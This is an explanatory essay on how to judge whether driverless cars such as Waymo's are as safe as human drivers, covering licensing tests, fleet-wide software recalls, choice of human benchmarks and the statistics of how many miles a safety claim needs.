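# Judging whether a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver when only part of its driving has been tested

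## Why a short driving test convinces us about people but not about machines

Most countries license human drivers based on a short test. In Britain, the practical test includes about 40 minutes of driving. The government's guide, *What happens during the test*, lists five parts: an eyesight check, questions on vehicle safety, general driving, reversing and a stretch of independent driving. A candidate who passes may drive on nearly every road, including at night, in snow or on a motorway, although the examiner may not have seen them drive in any of these conditions.

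People doubt self-driving cars much more. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, covered about 50 million miles without a human driver in four US cities between 2021 and 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. That is a hundred times as far as someone drives in fifty years at 10,000 miles a year. Yet *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 13% of US drivers said they trust riding in self-driving cars. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press report *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

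Some of this doubt probably comes from unfamiliarity. The rest is better founded and concerns how much we can infer about untested driving from a sample.

### The terms of the comparison

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving under specified conditions, with no human supervising. Driver assistance also steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and stay ready to take over. On the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, the assistance systems in ordinary cars, such as Ford's BlueCruise, are Level 2. Level 3 cars, which are very rare, drive themselves under specified conditions while a person sits ready to take over when asked. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. Level 5, driving without human input under all conditions, does not yet exist.

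Miles driven with an attentive person at the wheel measure the person and the software together, so they provide different evidence from driverless miles, which are driven with no human driver in the vehicle (Waymo calls these rider-only miles).

A developer designs each system for certain roads, speeds, weather and hours, which are called its operating conditions or, in the standards, its operational design domain. The test sample is the set of roads, conditions and events that the system has encountered in testing, and it is always smaller than the operating conditions. A crash rate is the number of vehicles involved in crashes of a given severity per million miles driven. People compare the system with a human benchmark, which is the human crash rate or sometimes a mathematical model of a human driver.

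Much of the difficulty falls on outsiders, who must judge the system without control over its software, its logs or the choice of tests. Insurers are usually outsiders, and so are residents of streets where the cars run. They hear that a car drives as safely as a person throughout its operating conditions, but they have evidence only from the test sample.

### What a driving examiner already knows

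An examiner can conclude so much from 40 minutes because the candidate is human, and examiners already know a great deal about humans. In the eyesight check, for example, the candidate reads one number plate from 20 metres away. Nobody then asks whether the candidate can also pick out a cyclist, a traffic cone or a child between parked cars, because human sight is similar enough from person to person that reading the number plate is sufficient evidence.

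A candidate for a driving test has spent some seventeen years among other people. They have crossed roads on foot and ridden in the back of cars, they know that a child may follow a ball into the street, and they do not want to get hurt. The examiner only needs to find out whether they can handle a car in traffic, and a few manoeuvres are a fair way to do that.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman wrote in *a driver test for self driving cars* (2016) that the road test is only half of getting a licence, and the other half is "being 16". American states refuse a licence to a 12-year-old, however well the child drives, because they use age as a proxy for maturity, which includes noticing that something is wrong, improvising, and making allowance for another driver's bad day. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, add supervised instruction and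 compulsory insurance to the safeguards that supplement the test. They argue that there is no comparable way to check the maturity of software's judgment through tests alone.

We still only assume that human drivers have this background knowledge. De Freitas and colleagues (2021) write in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* that people are presumed, "rightly or wrongly", to have common sense in situations the test doesn't cover, and that automated vehicles are not and probably should not be.

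The California Highway Patrol's "traffic break" illustrates the presumption. A patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. Hogan (2026), in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls meeting one soon after moving to the state. He had never heard of traffic breaks and was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that on 6 November 2026 a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to overtake a traffic break and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

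### Why the inference fails for software

A driving system gets its abilities from engineering and training on data, not from a human childhood, so it can succeed at something people find hard and still fail at something they find easy. Waymo's cars handle dense city traffic every day, but in the spring of 2026 some of them drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo described the events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In Phoenix, cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones five times on a single day in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

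Experience on the same kind of road had not prevented this. Waymo said its cars had driven on California highways for years before it began offering public freeway rides in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

A self-driving car's errors may also be unlike human ones. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes drove on before the bus had finished loading or unloading. Human drivers pass school buses too, presumably usually from impatience or inattention. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes its cars' error to a software feature meant to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. While a car was yielding, the software could classify it as an obstruction to the bus, and the car then drove on to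 stop obstructing it.

The feature behind that fault had been in the software for some time without causing the behaviour, which appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. An examiner who tested a car at a school bus in July could have correctly passed it, but the result would have been out of date by the middle of September. Human drivers also change, but no one's way of anticipating other traffic is replaced overnight.

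Liu and colleagues argue that testers should not look only for strange situations. Modern driving systems are often black boxes, meaning that even a specialist cannot tell from their inner workings why they act as they do, and they may fail in routine driving as well as in rare cases. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. This suggests that testing only strange situations would miss many of the conditions in which these vehicles crash. It does not show that the software is poor at ordinary driving, because most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, and most crashes would happen there even if the software handled them very well.

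These failures also don't prove that the cars are dangerous on average. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault. It also reported none from the closed-lane events of autumn 2026, though a separate recall in the same week, over officers directing traffic by hand, did follow a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A car could make baffling mistakes and still crash less often than people do, but such mistakes are a reason not to infer general competence from a few good performances.

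### One fault in every car

A human driver's bad habit stays with that driver, but the automated cars in a fleet run the same software, so a fault in it is present in all of them. In the school-bus filing, Waymo reported 3,067 affected vehicles, 100% of them with the defect. The construction-zone recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all of them defective. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another fleet-wide defect, in which cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane.

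Suppose one human driver in a thousand would misread a certain arrangement of cones. If ten thousand people drive past it, about ten will misread it. If ten thousand cars with identical software drive past, hardly any will misread it unless the software can't handle the arrangement, in which case a great many may, though not necessarily all, because speed, light and surrounding traffic differ from car to car. Averaged over many such arrangements, the people and the software could have the same error rate, but the software's errors would come in clusters, as they did with the seven cars on 18 May.

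Cars in a fleet share nearly the same driver, which also makes evidence faster to gather. Every mile by any car adds to that driver's record, so a fleet can build up more experience in months than a person does in a lifetime. Repairs can also reach every car quickly. Waymo updated all 3,067 of its cars for the school-bus fault in under two weeks.

But an update also means that the earlier miles were driven by a different version of the software, and it may not fix the problem. Claims Journal reports that most of the school-bus violations NHTSA is now examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. The freeway fault also persisted after an update. Waymo updated its software in June 2026 and resumed freeway driving, but Rivers counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The recall that followed covered 4,488 vehicles.

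### How good is the test for people?

Defenders of automated driving can fairly reply that the licence test is weak evidence about people too. *Learning to Drive Safely*, a review of research on the learner period, reports that crash rates are low while learners drive under supervision and highest just after they get their licence. The rates then fall quickly for about six months and more slowly afterwards. In *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) interviewed new drivers about this early improvement, and they reported changes in their skill, thrill-seeking and feelings about being a driver. If the test passed only people who had finished learning to drive, new drivers would improve much less after passing it.

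Licensing authorities seem to know this. Many of them put new drivers on a restricted or probationary licence for one to three years, according to *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (2022). *Learning to Drive Safely* finds substantial evidence that such graduated schemes improve safety, but reports that many evaluations of driver education found no safety benefit. *Teen driver system modeling* reports that, even with these precautions, 2,820 people aged 13 to 19 died in motor vehicle crashes in the United States in 2016. That figure is not limited to drivers.

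The reply is right that the driving test is weak, but this is weaker support for the machines than it first appears, because society has other reasons to accept a weak test for people. Insurers have decades of records on how badly new drivers do and set their prices accordingly. One teenager's poor judgment also doesn't affect four thousand cars on the same morning, as a fault in shared software can.

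In *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (University of Michigan, 2015), Michael Sivak thought that the usual reasoning for giving young drivers a restricted licence did not apply to self-driving cars. A young driver grows more capable in general, whereas a self-driving car either has the hardware and software for a situation or lacks it, and practice in other situations will not help. He thought a restricted licence could still suit a manufacturer that keeps its cars out of conditions such as snow or darkness until better equipment is ready. His distinction now looks too sharp, since developers use what happens on the road to revise the software, but the improvement comes through a new release, which someone has to check again.

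A driving record is a better standard for self-driving cars than a driving test. Unlike new drivers, they already have one. IIHS found that over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. How much we can conclude from this result depends on which crashes it includes.

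### Why minor crashes are common and deaths are rare

Most driving errors don't cause a collision, because no one is in the way or someone else brakes. Many collisions happen at low speed, in a car park or a queue, and damage only the vehicles. A death usually requires high speed or an unprotected person, an error that nobody corrects in time, and an impact that belts, airbags and doctors cannot make survivable. Each of these conditions further reduces the number of errors that end in a death.

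Companies have reported crashes involving automated systems much more thoroughly than people report their own. IIHS examined 736 public-road crashes in which an automated system was engaged, and judged only 22% of them serious enough that a person would probably have told the police. Companies had to report even very small events. Until a rule change in 2025, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. About half of all human crashes go unreported.

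Waymo had 64 police-reportable crashes in its 50 million driverless miles, or about 1.3 per million. That rate is 68% lower than the human rate, which implies roughly 4 per million for people. A person who drives half a million miles in a lifetime would therefore have about two such crashes. Koopman and Wagner use an average of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, or one per two hundred driving lifetimes.

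Human drivers average about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a system that has driven 50 million miles without one has not yet been shown to kill less often than people do. Showing that would take far more miles. Minor crashes happen often enough to compare, but using them to predict deaths is another inference from observed driving to unobserved driving. A system that is very good at avoiding minor crashes in city traffic might still have a flaw that matters only at 65 miles an hour.

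Anyone who has to support or judge a claim of human-level safety does best to begin by establishing which human driver, which harm and which roads the claim refers to. Those choices determine how many miles of driving the claim needs, and the next step is to find out which situations those miles did not include. Track tests and simulation can cover some of the missing situations, and takeovers and near misses give early signals while crashes are still few. Crash records from public roads become useful later, when there are enough to compare. At each stage, outsiders also need a way to check the evidence, most of which comes from the developer.

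## Stating the claim: which human driver, which harm and which roads

In San Francisco, about 0.39 human-driven vehicles per million miles are in a crash that kills or seriously injures someone. In Phoenix the figure is 0.10. Waymo uses both figures as human benchmarks on its Safety Impact web page, which covers its driverless miles up to June 2026. A self-driving car with a rate of 0.2 in both cities would be in such crashes about half as often as human drivers in San Francisco and twice as often as those in Phoenix. Whether that car is "as safe as a human" therefore depends on which drivers it is compared with.

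### Everyone who drives in the area

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the counties where it operates. It takes the crashes from police records and the miles from state traffic data. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

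Waymo made this choice mainly because it wants to know how its cars change the status quo, which is what researchers usually ask first about a new vehicle technology, such as automatic emergency braking. The choice is also practical, because states publish crashes and mileage for drivers as a whole. Waymo knows of no public data that would give comparable rates for taxi drivers, and local figures for the miles people drive drunk are hard to produce.

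The average-driver benchmark suits a city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries on its streets. It is rather low for a passenger choosing a ride. In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2021) describes a system that only matches the average driver as "somewhere between drunk and sober".

### People in newer cars

Part of a robotaxi's safety advantage may come from the car rather than the computer driving it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a fleet with 10% fewer deaths than average, entirely because its cars have automatic emergency braking, which most older cars lack. Each of these cars is more dangerous with the computer driving than with a person driving, but the emergency braking more than makes up for the difference in the comparison with the average car. Koopman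 and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis of a driver assistance feature whose early adopters had an estimated crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than with it off.

Comparing the system with people who drive recent models removes much of the advantage it gets from newer equipment. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles in which its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims than drivers in general and 86% fewer than drivers of cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. For bodily injury claims, the reductions were 92% and 90%. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain little of Waymo's lead, at least in insurance claims.

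### A sober driver who is watching the road

Goodall estimated how much less often than the average driver a person crashes when sober, rested, attentive and cautious. He used a video study of more than 3,500 American drivers, in which analysts classified 905 crashes and 19,732 short samples of ordinary driving by what the driver was doing. Driving that met all four conditions, or "model driving", made up about 18.7% of the ordinary driving but only 12.3% of the crashes. Drivers as a whole therefore crashed about 1.5 times as often as model drivers (0.187/0.123). That works out to 20.2 crashes per million miles for all drivers and 13.5 for model drivers, a third fewer.

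Nearly all the improvement came from paying attention. Excluding only drunk driving lowered the rate from 20.2 to 20.1 crashes per million miles. But the study counted even low-speed contacts that caused no damage, and alcohol could matter much more in fatal crashes. Drivers with a child in the back seat had a lower rate than the model driver, at 6.7.

Waymo uses a mathematical model of an attentive driver, which it calls NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". A conflict is a situation in which road users will collide unless somebody acts. The NIEON driver is sober and already looking at the hazard when it develops. The model predicts when such a driver would respond and how.

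Setting the response time is difficult because real traffic rarely provides a clear moment at which to start the clock. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) summarises a solution, which is to start it when events begin to contradict what the driver expected. For example, if the driver expects a car at a side road to stay there, the clock starts when the car begins to edge out. Evidence then builds up until it is clear that the driver must brake or swerve. Waymo's researchers fitted a straight line relating response time to the length of this build-up, using the responses of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. The resulting model responds sooner to a car that shoots out than to one that drifts slowly across a lane line. Raising the line's intercept, or starting value, makes the model slower and the benchmark easier to beat.

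The model then brakes with steadily increasing force up to a maximum, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models. It can also swerve. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that Waymo runs the model three times (once braking only, once swerving left and once swerving right) and keeps the best result. A person would have to choose one of the three and might choose badly.

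Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, acknowledge that no such driver exists, since everybody looks away from the road at times. This makes NIEON a demanding standard, but it is lenient in another respect. Waymo notes that the model tests only collision avoidance and starts from the situation the automated system was in when the conflict began. If the system approached a junction too fast, the model driver also arrives too fast, so the comparison cannot reveal a failure to slow down earlier. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with TU Delft, which can also represent a driver who anticipates trouble and avoids the conflict altogether. Waymo has released research code for the underlying model under a non-commercial licence, so academics can examine how it works.

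Waymo does not publish a crash rate for the attentive driver because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively, since the same person may be attentive at one junction and distracted at the next. Goodall avoided this problem by using filmed samples, but his rates come from a national study that defines a crash much more broadly than police do, so they cannot directly replace a local benchmark. NIEON is more useful for judging particular situations. For example, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Waymo's system in 16 simulated conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes.

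### The "careful and competent" driver

British law uses a similar driver as its standard. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must write safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. Vehicles could meet the first aim but not the second. If robotaxis drew enough passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer per mile than cars, total deaths could rise even if each vehicle drove very well.

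The draft principles appear in the UK Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The department treats careful and competent driving as a minimum. It considers this a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes distracted and drunk drivers as well as skilled drivers who are careless. When it asked what the phrase meant, people listed behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, but no clear definition emerged. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition of a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

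The department decided against a numerical target, partly because early British deployments will be too small to show whether a system has met one. It reasons instead that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. Driving examiners make a similar inference about people, but it is much less reliable when the driver is software.

The draft also says that any comparison with human data should use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This makes sense as a standard, but, as with Waymo's NIEON, nobody records how far such people drive.

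### Choosing the harm and the roads

Waymo's main outcomes are crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag inflates, and crashes with serious injury or worse, meaning that police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. If the last category left out deaths, a system whose crashes killed people instead of injuring them would appear safer. Up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than the benchmark, and 95% fewer with serious injury or worse. Waymo does not give a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles for one.

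A claim must also state whether it covers every crash or only those that were the system's fault. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical robotaxi fleet that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. The other driver is blamed each time, but the robotaxis' unexpected braking may be contributing. Koopman and Widen therefore want a system to do better than human drivers both on crashes it causes and on all crashes. Waymo's figures include all crashes regardless of fault.

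Some harms do not appear in crash rates. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues that comparisons limited to collisions leave out robotaxis that park in bike lanes or block emergency vehicles. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody definitively showed that any of these had injured a person, but delaying an ambulance or fire engine could lead to a death without a collision.

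The choice of roads can change the result as much as the choice of driver. Koopman and Widen cite Pennsylvania figures in which the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A system that drove only on the safest type could therefore have about a fifth of the death rate of people driving on the most dangerous type, even if it drove no better than they do. Koopman and Wagner recommend using death rates that match the system's operating conditions as the target, instead of a generic national rate.

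Waymo's adjustment for location accounts for some of this, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Its benchmark also excludes freeways, and neither its cars nor the human drivers in the benchmark drove much in snow. The 95% reduction is therefore evidence about city streets in mild climates. It is not direct evidence about freeways, where Waymo says it has driven only limited miles so far.

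### Equal, better, and free of unreasonable risk

Even after specifying the driver, the harm and the roads, a developer may be claiming that its system is as safe as human drivers, safer than them, or free of unreasonable risk. The first two claims compare rates of harm, while the third involves a judgement about what risk the public should have to accept. ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles quoted in Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), defines a risk as unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

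A fleet can beat the human average and still pose an unreasonable risk. Waymo recalled every car over the school-bus fault of 2025, even though it had no collisions to report from it. Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA looks for particular defects or behaviours that it can link to a pattern of harm, and has not historically weighed them against a vehicle's overall record.

Waymo makes the same distinction. It uses crash data to argue that its cars are safer than people, but says these data do not establish whether the cars are safe enough. It makes that judgment before each release, supported by a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

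A United Nations forum adopted a regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk, and UN News (2026) reports that it must also match or exceed a competent human driver. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examines two earlier regulations, one UN and one EU, that define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but use human driving as the baseline for deciding which risks are acceptable. The earlier UN regulation does not tie that baseline to the system's operating conditions, so it does not specify which roads the human driver is assumed to be using.

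### Why finding no difference does not show equality

A crash rate that is "not statistically different" from the human rate is not proof that the two are equal, though developers with few miles may be tempted to present it that way. An example on Waymo's page shows why, though Waymo uses it to explain something else. In a school district, 300 of 1,000 students (30%) fail an exam. In one class, 10 of 20 (50%) fail, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

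This result doesn't show that the class is as good as the district, because 20 students are too few to tell. With the Poisson method that Waymo uses for crash counts, ten failures in a class of that size are compatible with an underlying average of about 5 to 18, and the district's rate would produce 6. The class could therefore be slightly better than the district or three times as bad. A shorter test makes this problem worse, because a developer that had driven hardly any miles would almost never find a significant difference from human drivers, however dangerous its cars were.

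To show equality, a developer must first state how much worse than the benchmark its system could be and still count as equal. This allowance is the equivalence margin. It then calculates an upper bound, the highest true crash rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence, usually 95%. If the human rate is *h* and the margin is *m*, the developer has shown equality when

upper bound ≤ (1 + *m*) × *h*.

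With a human rate of 0.20 per million miles and a margin of 10%, the upper bound must be no higher than 0.22. To show that the system is better than people, the upper bound must be below 0.20.

With a margin of zero, a system exactly as safe as people would fail the test at least 95% of the time, however far it drove, because a 95% upper bound is designed to fall below the true rate no more than 5% of the time. Allowing no margin may seem fairer to the public, but only a system safer than people would have a good chance of passing.

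The margin can also allow more deaths. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars 10% more deadly than human drivers had done all the driving that year, about 3,700 more people would have died. Someone other than the developer should probably choose the margin, and should do so before seeing the results.

### Is a better average enough?

The best-known argument for accepting a small improvement comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes their model of 500 possible futures. In one, Americans can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars improve with experience, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly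 perfect, and 580,000 lives are saved. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every future that Kalra and Groves examined.

Much of the gain comes from starting earlier, because the cars in the early scenario are nearly perfect five years before they go on sale in the delayed one. The argument therefore assumes that driving on public roads is what makes the software improve quickly. It also assumes that somebody can tell when a car is 10% safer, and Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to do so. RAND discloses that her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and says he had no influence on the work.

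Koopman and Widen accept that a self-driving system should do no more harm on balance than human drivers do, but they deny that this is enough. In one of their examples, road deaths fall by half, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. They admit that cases this specific are unlikely, but argue that the average does not show who gets hurt or whether the driving was negligent, that is, below the care an ordinary prudent person would take. The law does not excuse a negligent human driver for having a good record, and they write that even saving a thousand lives would not excuse a homicide.

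A serious reply is that if deaths did fall by half, banning the cars because of who the remaining victims were would leave twice as many people dead, and the additional deaths would matter just as much even though those victims are harder to identify in advance. But instead of accepting a fault or banning the fleet, regulators can usually require the company to repair the fault, or keep the cars off the affected roads until it does. The case for tolerating a known pattern of harm is weak when a software update could remove it, but stronger when a repair would take years.

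Harm can also shift from one group to another even when the car has no fault that engineers could easily repair. Koopman and Widen give the example of road deaths falling by half while pedestrian deaths double. Outsiders can check for this by asking for each group's rate. Up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. These figures are good evidence that Waymo has not reduced its average at the expense of those groups. They are not enough to show the same for smaller groups such as road workers or firefighters, whose injuries would hardly change the totals.

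The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kalra herself thought that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and that the right time to introduce the cars was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". The early-deployment argument is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it doesn't justify accepting an overall average as the only evidence when the developer could also report harm to particular groups and breaches of traffic law.

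### A claim that someone can test

A testable claim about crash rates can take this form:

> Vehicles running *this software* on *these roads, in these conditions*, are involved in *this kind of crash* at a rate per mile no more than *this margin* above the rate for *these human drivers*, with *this level of confidence*.

For Waymo in Phoenix, it might read:

> With 95% confidence, Waymo vehicles are involved in crashes with serious injury or worse at a rate per mile no more than 10% above that of all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas. This claim applies to Phoenix streets other than freeways, in the weather and at the hours of normal service, and to the software Waymo used there in the first half of 2026.

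The human benchmark there is 0.10 per million miles, so the data support this claim only if the upper bound for Waymo's cars is no higher than 0.11.

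## Calculating how many miles the claim needs

Cars that had no crashes causing serious injury or death would meet the Phoenix claim after about 27 million miles. Cars exactly as safe as the human drivers around them would need about 6.8 billion miles to have a good chance of meeting it. An outsider who has the benchmark and the number of crashes can repeat both calculations, which are short.

### Driving without a crash

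The simplest case is a system that drives *n* miles without any crash of the kind the claim covers. Let *F* be the chance of such a crash in any one mile, and *R* = 1 − *F* the chance of completing a mile without one. If every mile carries the same risk, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the others, the chance of completing *n* miles without such a crash is *R*ⁿ.

A system that only just fails to beat the benchmark might still complete the distance by luck. The test has to be long enough to make this unlikely. For a confidence level *C*, the chance of a lucky run should be no more than 1 − *C*, so the shortest sufficient test is the one where

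*R*ⁿ = 1 − *C*.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

At 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is very close to −3, and when *F* is tiny, ln(*R*) is almost exactly −*F*. The required distance is therefore about 3/*F*, or three divided by the crash rate. If human drivers have a certain kind of crash once per million miles, a self-driving car must drive about three million miles without one to show that it does better.

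If the car crashes during the test, the claim can still be supported, but it takes more miles. The Poisson distribution describes how counts of rare, independent events vary by chance. If a driver would average μ crashes over some distance, the chance of exactly *k* crashes is μᵏe⁻μ/*k*!. The distance needed after *k* crashes is the value of μ at which *k* or fewer would occur only 5% of the time, divided by the human crash rate.

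The table below does this for two human benchmarks. The first is Waymo's figure for human drivers, averaged over its five service areas, of 3.77 crashes with any reported injury per million miles. The second is the national death rate for the first half of 2026, an early estimate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

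| Events during the test | Events a human-level driver would average (μ) | Miles needed, injury crashes | Miles needed, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.8 million | 294 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.3 million | 465 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.7 million | 617 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.1 million | 760 million |
| 5 | 10.5 | 2.8 million | 1.0 billion |
| 10 | 17.0 | 4.5 million | 1.7 billion |

These distances are somewhat too short for a fleet with shared software, because its errors tend to come in clusters. Clustered events provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so the true uncertainty is larger than that calculated from the formula.

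### The RAND calculations of 2016

By the end of 2015, Google's self-driving cars (later Waymo's) had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. They had been in 11 crashes, two with injuries and none with deaths. That was too little driving to compare them with human drivers on injuries or deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles would be enough. They used 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

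Kalra and Paddock began with the zero-failure formula. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which they say carmakers sometimes accept for vehicle components, the distance would fall to about 64 million miles, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass half the time.

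The zero-failure formula only shows that a rate is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock next calculated how far a fleet must drive to find out what its rate is. The random error in a count of *x* events is about √*x*, so the relative error is 1/√*x*. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 of these errors on either side. To know the rate to within 20%, we need 1.96/√*x* = 0.2, which gives

*x* = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths.

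At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles before reaching 96 deaths, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. A safer fleet would need even longer, because it would drive more miles per death.

Their last calculation concerned a fleet that really is 20% safer than people, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. If *h* is the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate, the distance needed to show that the fleet is safer is

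*n* = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − λ))².

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence in a one-sided test, which checks only whether the fleet is better. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. The result is about 11 billion miles, over which human drivers would average 124 deaths and the fleet 99. Without the 0.842, the formula gives only 5 billion miles, but the fleet would then have an even chance of failing the test despite being safer. If the fleet were only 5% safer, the test would need 215 billion miles.

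| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That it is better, when it is truly 20% better (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by driving them before putting them on sale. Their formulas still hold, but a fleet of a hundred cars no longer gives a good estimate of how long the driving takes. Waymo says it now drives millions of miles a week. At five million a week, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in just over a year, although 11 billion would still take more than forty years.

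Their conclusion about timing has also held up. Waymo accumulated most of its driverless miles by running a taxi service, so passengers and other road users were exposed to the risk while the evidence was still being collected. Miles collected this way come too late to be used in deciding whether to allow a system onto the roads at all.

The human benchmark also changes. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles driven in 1994, 1.09 in 2013 and 1.02 in early 2026. As people and their cars become safer, a self-driving car must drive farther without a death to support the claim. The distance was 275 million miles at the 2013 rate and is 294 million at the 2026 rate.

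### Why 271 million miles are too few to judge deaths

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, close to RAND's 275 million. But Waymo says it has not driven enough in its service areas to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths.

Over that distance, drivers with the national death rate would average about 2.8 deaths and would have none about 6% of the time. Even a record with no deaths would therefore have just missed the usual 5% threshold, and Waymo's cars have been involved in at least three fatal crashes.

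*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study that reported the 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes, found no fatal crashes in the federal crash reports for highly automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. The first fatal crash was in January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. A passenger in another vehicle died, and nobody is blaming the Waymo, according to Shaban of NBC Bay Area.

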